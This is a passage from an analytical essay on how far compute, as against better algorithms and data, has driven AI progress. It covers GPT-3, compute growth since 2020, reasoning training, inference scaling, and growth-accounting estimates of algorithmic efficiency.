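Another reader thought the bottleneck had been researchers' time. This reader guessed that if someone had sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because they would have had to think of each experiment, program it and interpret the result. If they had instead received the recipe for a small GPT model, the reader thought, they could have had it running within a year. Training OpenAI's version with 6.7 billion parameters took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done in 140 days at full speed. Real training runs waste much of a machine's capacity,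 so a year is optimistic but not absurd for a model of that size, though the full GPT-3 would still have been out of reach.

1a3orn granted that the recipe might be the better gift, but asked what important AI system had ever worked without a lot of compute, and nobody in the discussion had a good example. The two positions are compatible, because a recipe can save years and still be of little use until someone can afford the machine. Historically, researchers found the recipe while machines were getting cheaper.

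### How much GPT-3 should have changed minds

If compute sets the pace of AI progress, larger compute budgets should keep producing better systems, and GPT-3 was strong evidence that they do. Anyone who in 2019 expected scaling to stall soon had good reason to revise that view substantially. GPT-3's arithmetic also improved sharply after a thirteenfold increase in compute, as one would expect if compute sets the pace.

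The argument that GPT-3 was built on old ideas is weaker, because although neural networks and next-word prediction were old, the transformer was recent. GPT-3 is also partial evidence that small teams can overtake richer rivals. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than Google, and it got ahead because it believed something about scaling that Google did not, though it still needed a supercomputer from Microsoft.

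Gwern was therefore right to expect much more from scaling, though GPT-3 gave him little reason to think scaling would be enough without further insight. Cotra was right to build a forecast around compute, but GPT-3 did not show how much would be required, which was the weakest part of her forecast. Yudkowsky could fairly say that no result from one large model shows how little compute a better design might need. But he had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and GPT-3 should have weakened that expectation more than it did, at least for AI built by human researchers. Hanson had more to retract about how AI would acquire knowledge than about compute, because a single simple program had learned from raw text what he thought people would have to put in piece by piece.

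## Compute growth since 2020 and the shift to reasoning training

After GPT-3, developers spent far more on training, and the compute used to train the leading language models grew about fivefold a year. In late 2024 they also began using compute for reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems step by step. Both developments complicate the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress. Most of the extra compute came from bigger budgets, whereas Sutton had attributed the growth in compute to cheaper hardware. For two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the most capable models improved quickly while using little more training compute than GPT-4 had.

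### Where the extra compute came from

A training run can use more compute if it has more chips, faster chips, or more time. Epoch AI measured how fast each of these has grown since 2018 among the largest models.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | About two fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | A third |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | Just over a quarter |

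The three factors multiply to about 3.6. Epoch AI's direct estimate of total growth over the period is higher, at 4.2 times a year, because some models are missing data on one or more of the factors. The fivefold figure covers only the years since 2020.

Sutton's argument rests on the price of computation, which depends on what a chip costs as well as how fast it is. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but is roughly 200 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent.

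Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about 2.3 times a year. Hardware price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, which is a little under 0.6 of a doubling, or about a quarter of the total. Over three years, compute at these rates grows 125-fold. Cheaper hardware alone would give 3.3-fold growth, and the remaining factor of 38 has to come from spending more on each run. With fixed budgets, developers would have needed four years to get the increase they got in one. Epoch AI separately finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, which implies that price-performance improves 1.43-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

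Sutton was right that researchers would soon have far more compute, but the reason he gave, the falling price of computation, explains only a minor part of the growth. Most of the growth depends on investors' willingness to pay, which depends on results. GPT-3 and its successors persuaded people to fund bigger training runs, so AI progress was partly a cause of the growth in compute as well as a result of it.

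### How quickly a pace set by money can change

A new generation of chips takes years of engineering, but a company can multiply its budget as soon as it secures funding. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown faster than any chipmaker has ever improved its products. It spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

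Spending can also fall quickly. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin estimated that the industry's capital spending for the year was perhaps $600 billion, and that the new data centres would need to bring in about as much revenue every year to reward investors. If investors stopped believing in that revenue and budgets froze, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 1.5-fold a year, even if chips kept improving at the same rate. A forecaster who relied on Moore's Law could miss this slowdown, just as they would have missed the earlier boom.

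Physical supply also limits how much computing power developers can buy. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster than this supply, partly because the runs use a larger share of the chips and partly because they last longer. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. If three-month runs lengthened by 53 percent a year, they would last almost eleven months after three years, by which time a rival who had waited for better chips might have overtaken the developer. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

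Scarcity has made computing power more expensive for some buyers, whereas Sutton assumed its price would keep falling. Wiblin reported that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50 percent since December 2025 because demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips.

### GPT-4.5 and the disappointment of early 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as the company's largest model yet and a further step in scaling up pretraining. According to *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's notes on an interview with the model's developers, OpenAI used each whole number in the GPT series to stand for a hundredfold increase in compute, so a half step meant about a tenfold increase.

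Many users could hardly tell that GPT-4.5 was an improvement. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison found the model oddly slow and quoted the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute but only limited improvements. Karpathy had noticed the same thing with GPT-4. He took part in an event to find prompts on which it clearly beat GPT-3.5, and good examples were scarce. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks".

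The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a fairer picture. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model, on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the scores Epoch AI has published:

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 129 |
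| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147 |

GPT-4.5 was the best model without reasoning training, nine points ahead of GPT-4o. Its developers said they could still predict the loss, so the scaling laws had not failed. It disappointed people mainly because OpenAI had already released o1, a better model with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

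### How reasoning training works

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI began training its base models further in 2023 or 2024, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check and fine-tuning on high-quality data. The first of these models available to the public was o1-preview, released in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model.

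*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of the training. Each step uses 48 mathematics problems with known answers. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of working before it gives a solution. A program marks every final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem.

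Suppose the model solves a problem in four of its 16 attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. After many such steps, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on a dead end, become common without anyone having to program them.

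If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 15 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts. At 0.01 percent per attempt, it succeeds in about one of every 600 sets of 16. So a better pretrained model can learn from harder problems. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from openly published models that reinforcement learning works much better after more pretraining.

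Reasoning training yields little information per unit of computation. One training step can produce 11 million tokens, for which the model receives 768 right-or-wrong grades. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would supply 11 million corrections, one for each prediction.

### Spending compute on the answer

Reasoning models also use much more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens and 10^16 to write 50,000.

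The extra tokens help because a model can do only a fixed amount of calculation before it produces each one. When adding large numbers, a model that writes down each carried digit can read it back at the next column, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones. Extra compute also allows more attempts. If a model is right 20 percent of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 89 percent of the time. Cottier notes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that models such as o3 and R1 keep improving as users spend more on running them.

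Some of the progress since 2024 came from paying more per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links about half of the measured gains on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to higher spending on inference, and finds that the cost of running the best models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Wiblin argued early in 2026 that AI might soon cost more than the people it replaced, but withdrew most of this in July after seeing an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It looked at software tasks that models complete about half the time, and found that costs had risen because the tasks had become longer, while staying at about 3 percent of what a person would charge. This is one analysis of one benchmark, but it suggests that the gains did not come simply from paying more and more for the same amount of work.

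### How reinforcement learning scales

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. He estimated that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the improvement from 100 times more inference compute, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Epoch AI replied that the data were too limited, because Ord relied mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1, which the company had published without numbers on the compute axis.

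Even if Ord's ratio is right, scaling up reinforcement learning can take less total compute than scaling up inference for a widely used model, because a developer trains the model once but runs inference every time someone asks a question. Suppose a model's reinforcement learning takes one unit of compute and its users will consume 100 units over its lifetime. Under Ord's ratio, using ten times the inference compute gives the same improvement as using a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute. The first would add 900 units to the total and the second 99.

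Khatri and colleagues provided much better data, from experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of test problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute rises:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In a made-up example, a model starts at 21 percent with a ceiling of 61 percent, B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 2,000 GPU-hours. It solves 41 percent after 2,000 GPU-hours, 57 percent after 20,000 and just under 61 percent after 200,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 points.

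Their main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. This shows that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but over a much smaller range of compute than the pretraining laws, which hold across many orders of magnitude. The researchers also kept the model and the problems fixed, so the curve's ceiling applies only to that combination.

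Making the calculations in the network's last layer more precise raised the performance ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, while other popular techniques changed only how fast the model approached the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers these experiments, reports that model size mattered most and that a much larger model matched the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

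Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look best with little compute can be worse with a lot of it. Their final recipe was a well-tested combination of existing techniques. A change in numerical precision produced gains that extra compute could not, but testing which ideas would still work at larger scale took a great deal of compute.

### Better models on similar training compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on the ECI, 24 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold growth a year would have meant 56 times as much. The fivefold trend follows the models with the most compute, which were often not the best. Transformer's *Where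 have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals.

This appears to count against the view that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, but reasoning training explains much of it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a base model, and R1 scores almost seven points higher. For R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, the reinforcement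 learning took only 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning started at such a small share of training compute that developers could expand it enormously with little effect on the total. Increasing that 3.75 percent tenfold raises total training compute by only a third. A second tenfold increase makes the new total about three and a half times larger. OpenAI increased this kind of compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so the period of expansion with little effect on the total could not last long. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected it to end within about a year, after which further gains would again require much more compute.

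Better data probably contributed too. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks it is the most likely reason that models improved without much more training compute. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. A small model can also learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3 percent as much training compute. But the usual figures for the smaller model leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

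Compute also went to other uses. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of this paid for experiments, which don't count towards the final training run. So the companies kept using more compute overall, and only the compute used in the final training of the best models stayed nearly flat.

The credit is hard to divide between these explanations because longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and the new style of reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, most likely because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth,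 a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If that date is right, something other than reasoning training must have started the acceleration, and better data is an obvious candidate.

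### Pretraining in 2026 and Kaplan's argument

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Growth of 14 points a year from the score of o1-mini, which was released with o1-preview, would have brought the best score to only about 167 by then.

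Progress in pretraining also picked up again. In figures that OpenAI published in November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cited the same figures as confirmation that pretraining still had room to improve. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, arrived about three months ahead of the trend, which Wiblin attributed to a new pretraining run. These results fit Epoch AI's forecast that developers would return to larger runs, though better methods may explain part of the fall in loss.

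Pachocki proposed using the loss to slow AI down. Each company would agree to limits on how low its loss could go, and would not pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December 2026 that this measure misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches them to write code and solve science problems. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, a problem that *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) also points out. Companies facing such a limit could do more reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains.

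Kaplan was writing about safety, but his point also limits what the scaling laws can show about the pace of AI. Those laws do not cover reinforcement learning or long answers, and by 2026 companies were putting large amounts of compute into both.

### A new idea or another general method

People who think new ideas set the pace of progress can cite reasoning training as a clear example. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and disappointed its users, while models with the same pretraining loss far outperformed it after a new kind of training. OpenAI had GPT-4 by March 2023 but did not release a reasoning model for another 18 months. For some of that time, the hardware and the base model may have been good enough, and only the training method was missing.

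Still, the recipe was hardly the kind of deep insight Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. Learning by trial and error was decades old, and it had already worked well in AlphaGo Zero, where the signal of success was clear. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only four months after o1-preview. The method also closely fits Sutton's description of a general method, since it combines learning with a kind of search, includes no hand-written rules for solving problems, and improves with more compute both in training and in use. It did not work much earlier because it depends on a capable base model. Before AI agents suddenly became useful for programming in late 2025, critics had been saying that they needed some new ability, such as learning continuously from experience. Wiblin saw no progress on any of the proposed abilities, and concluded that "yet again scaling and reinforcement learning worked".

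The second reading seems closer to the truth, with one amendment to the compute-paced view. Reasoning training arrived as compute grew, as that view predicts, but it also raised the rate of progress from 6 ECI points a year to 14. A forecast made in 2023 by extending the trend in pretraining compute alone would have correctly predicted further progress but badly underestimated its speed.

It is still unclear how widely the method applies. It works best where a program can mark the answers, and people have to build most of the tasks and tests. For Wiblin, one of the main open questions is whether skills learned from checkable problems carry over to work such as running a small business. When a company put a Claude-based system in charge of a shop in San Francisco, the system managed daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. In about three months, the shop's bank balance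 fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent.

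## Measuring how much came from compute and how much from algorithms

Developers improved their methods and bought more compute at the same time, so the results of the best models alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by swapping or by fitting. In a swap, they run old software on new hardware, or new software on old hardware, and compare the results. In fitting, they fit a formula that includes compute and date to results from many systems built over several years, then attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to better methods. Swaps are more trustworthy because researchers control what changes. But retraining the largest language models with the methods of ten years ago would cost far too much, so most estimates for language models come from fitting.

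### Swaps outside AI

A White House advisory report made one such comparison famous. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark task in production planning. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

Because these factors multiply, it would be misleading to say that algorithms did 43 times as much as hardware. It is fairer to count doublings. A thousandfold gain is about 10 doublings and a 43,000-fold gain about 15.4, so hardware supplied 39 percent of the doublings and algorithms 61 percent. In general, if compute grows by a factor c and better methods are worth a factor a, the share due to methods is

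ln a / (ln a + ln c)

Economists call this kind of calculation growth accounting.

Production planning belongs to a family of problems called linear programming, where progress was unusually fast and easy to measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark that ran commercial programs from different years on the same hardware to solve 1,892 related problems. The time needed halved every 13 months for 21 years, which is about 19 halvings, while Moore's Law gave between 10 and 11. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold such programs, so he had a reason to show large gains. Progress later slowed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports that between about 2001 and 2020, computers could solve linear programs 9 times faster and a harder class of problems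 50 times faster because of better algorithms, while hardware improved 20-fold.

In 2013, Katja Grace studied several fields and found that hardware and software had each supplied about half of the progress in chess and Go programs. She estimated how many rating points a program gains when its hardware doubles in speed, and credited software with all the improvement that Moore's Law could not explain. Grace suggested treating her figures as optimistic, because people notice fast progress more than slow, and problems with good measures probably improve faster than others.

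In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared old software on new hardware with new software on old hardware. They used SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a 2019 computer, while solvers from 2016 and 2019 ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software helped roughly as much as two decades of better hardware. The researchers had to choose problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the old machines and programs, and a different choice might have favoured one group.

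These famous cases are not typical of computing as a whole. Ho and colleagues also describe a survey of more than 100 algorithm families, which found that many had stagnated, while 30 to 43 percent had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown applied the same idea to AI by fixing the result and measuring the compute needed to reach it. They retrained well-known image-recognition networks from public code and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes over the photographs and did half as much calculation on each pass.

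Researchers call this fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance "algorithmic progress", although most estimates also include gains from better data. The factor of 44 is a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the old method would need 44 times as much compute to match the new one.

The exact figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. But the method also leaves out any gain from AlexNet itself. Earlier systems had never reached its accuracy, so nobody could measure how much compute it saved.

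Over the same seven years, Moore's Law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper, so by that comparison algorithms supplied 61 percent of the combined doublings. But the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mainly because developers used more chips and spent more money. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain since a starting date. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth by the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Algorithms account for only 20 percent of the doublings in that rise.

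Better methods therefore look more important than compute if only cheaper chips are counted, and much less important if all the compute that developers bought is counted. The first comparison is relevant to Sutton's argument about the falling price of computation, and the second to the broader view that compute sets the pace of AI progress.

### Fitting a formula to language models

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models. They started from the Chinchilla formula, with N parameters and D training tokens, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more useful every year:

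N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates of improvement. The researchers replaced N and D in the formula with N_eff and D_eff, then fitted the constants to the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text.

Effective compute is proportional to the effective number of parameters, N_eff, times the effective amount of data, D_eff. If N_eff doubles every 24 months and D_eff every 12, effective compute doubles three times in two years, or once every eight months. These two rates are invented, but eight months is close to what Ho and colleagues found. It means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell almost threefold a year. The estimate is very uncertain. The first version of their paper gave a range of about 5 to 14 months, and the version published later that year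 widened it to between 2 and 22 months. The wider range corresponds to anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Extending the central rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while the compute used in training grew about a millionfold. Compute then accounts for 58 percent of the doublings and better methods for 42 percent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same estimate as covering 2012 to 2023, with a ten-million-fold rise in compute, which would lower the share of better methods to 38 percent. The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding a growth rate over many years. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data.

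Ho and colleagues also divided the credit between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages over the order in which the improvements arrive. Suppose more compute alone would lower the loss by 1.2, better algorithms alone by 0.5, and both together by 2.0. Compute lowers the loss by 1.2 if it comes first and by 1.5 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 1.35, and algorithms get the remaining 0.65. When they applied this method to their fitted model, compute received 60 to 95 percent of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40 percent.

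Algorithms accounted for a smaller share of progress in comparisons between more recent models. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a collection of such estimates, reports that Ho gives little weight to this decline. In MIT CSAIL's summary of the research, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu explained that algorithms had probably improved at a steady rate while growth in compute spending sped up. If that is right, the share of algorithms could rise again if spending growth slowed, even if algorithms improved no faster than before.

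### What logarithmic shares assume

Growth accounting treats compute and methods as two factors that multiply, which assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If a method saves threefold in a small run but thirtyfold in a large one, the extra tenfold saving depends on both the method and the larger run, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important efficiency gains in language models grow with scale.

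The gains from different improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes to language models separately, and multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Combining the gains claimed for individual improvements would therefore overstate the field's progress.

If methods had stood still, progress might have slowed by more or less than their 42 percent share, because the amount of compute bought might also have changed. Investors might have lost interest and bought much less, or companies might have bought more to make up for the lack of new ideas.

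### Newer estimates

Estimates published since 2024 disagree even more widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored models by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from families of models trained in the same way, which gave 0.168 on average. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. But the result is very sensitive to k. One family of Meta's Llama models gave a yearly factor of 4, and another gave 20.

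In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted most was 60-fold.

Two other estimates come from retraining small models. For *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used records from a contest in which entrants retrain a version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. For Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed most of the evidence and made a guess, which he said might change from one day to the next.

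The last column of the table shows what share of the growth in effective compute would come from better methods and data if training compute grew fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives that rate for the most compute-intensive models.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Uncertainty | Share from methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retraining small models with methods and text from different years | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 22% |
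| Gundlach | Speed contest with fixed data and model size | 1.6 | No range given | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to larger scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves | 32% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability compared with training compute | 6 | 1 to 50 | 53% |
| Ho's own guess | Judgement, including training after pretraining | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 59% |
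| Scher | Falling minimum compute for each level of ability | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80% interval around his forecast of 20 for the next year) | 63–72% |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's contest fixes the data and model size, so it leaves out most of what changed between GPT-2 and the models of 2026. Scher measures how little compute developers need to match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, which is usually easier than reaching a new one. The period he studies also includes the start of reasoning training, while the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining.

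Noise accounts for some of the rest. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240-million-fold a year. Scher and others avoid such results by taking medians or averages, but they often have only a handful of models at each level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models automated AI research and finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains matters more than all the other uncertainties combined.

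### Whitfill's objection

Parker Whitfill raised the most serious statistical objection to the fitted models. Ho and colleagues' formula depends on the year but not on the developer, so it assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, although some clearly have better methods than others. For example, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares two models with similar scores, one of which needed about a fiftieth of the other's compute. It attributes the improvement in efficiency about equally to knowledge that all developers shared and to advantages of particular firms.

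These differences bias the estimate if they affect how much data or compute a laboratory uses. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes how the bias could run in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the fitted formula will attribute some of the benefit of the methods to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with excellent methods may instead collect less data because it can lead the field without as much. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and the formula will overestimate algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias.

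To find the likely direction of the error, Whitfill compared the fitted formula with experiments that kept the method fixed and varied only the data. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in those experiments, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first rough calculation suggested that they had overstated the rate about ninefold. A correction that large, applied to total progress, would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 1.13-fold, and the 22,000-fold gain since 2014 to about threefold.

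That correction is probably much too large. Ho and colleagues usually fitted their formula without a floor on the loss, which makes the exponents smaller, as it did in the 2020 scaling laws. Some of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 therefore comes from the missing floor rather than from how laboratories choose their data. They also reported that including a floor did not change their estimate of the doubling time in practice. Whitfill warned that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. His objection shows that the true rate could lie well outside the published ranges, but it does not provide a better estimate. He recommended experiments that vary the method and the compute independently.

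### Distillation, benchmark tuning and double counting

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, looks like very fast algorithmic progress because the usual figures leave out the larger model's compute. It helps developers catch up, but a developer with only the small model's compute budget cannot use it to surpass the best existing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but developers do not always reveal how they made their training data, so some distilled models may remain in the analysis.

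A separate problem is that developers can choose training data that resembles benchmark questions, and the resulting scores exaggerate how much better a model is at other work. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about the fast estimates, because newer models have also improved at tasks outside the benchmarks.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some companies' figures for algorithmic progress count the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that this progress was about fourfold a year. In Byrnes's example, a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and drops to 40 percent, until its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times as fast, but if compute is measured by the number of chips, the company's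 growth in compute already includes this gain. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and is only guessing how Amodei reached his figure.

### How much of the gain is better data

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models were better at learning from text or had better text to learn from. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better text was the main cause of the improvement. His example was Qwen3, a Chinese model that performed far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 had learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers had added large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and question-answering text aimed at the skills they wanted. Millidge also pointed out that the training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had annual revenue of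 about a billion dollars.

Millidge offered no measurements, but he proposed testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute for each. Patel and Han later did this on a small scale, combining seven published training recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

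At 10^19 FLOP, about 1/31,000 of GPT-3's training compute, the newest data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Counted in doublings, about two thirds of the gain came from data. The newest data and recipe together gave only about a 15-fold gain, while multiplying the two factors would give 44. Noise may explain part of the gap, but the gap is another reason not to assume that gains multiply.

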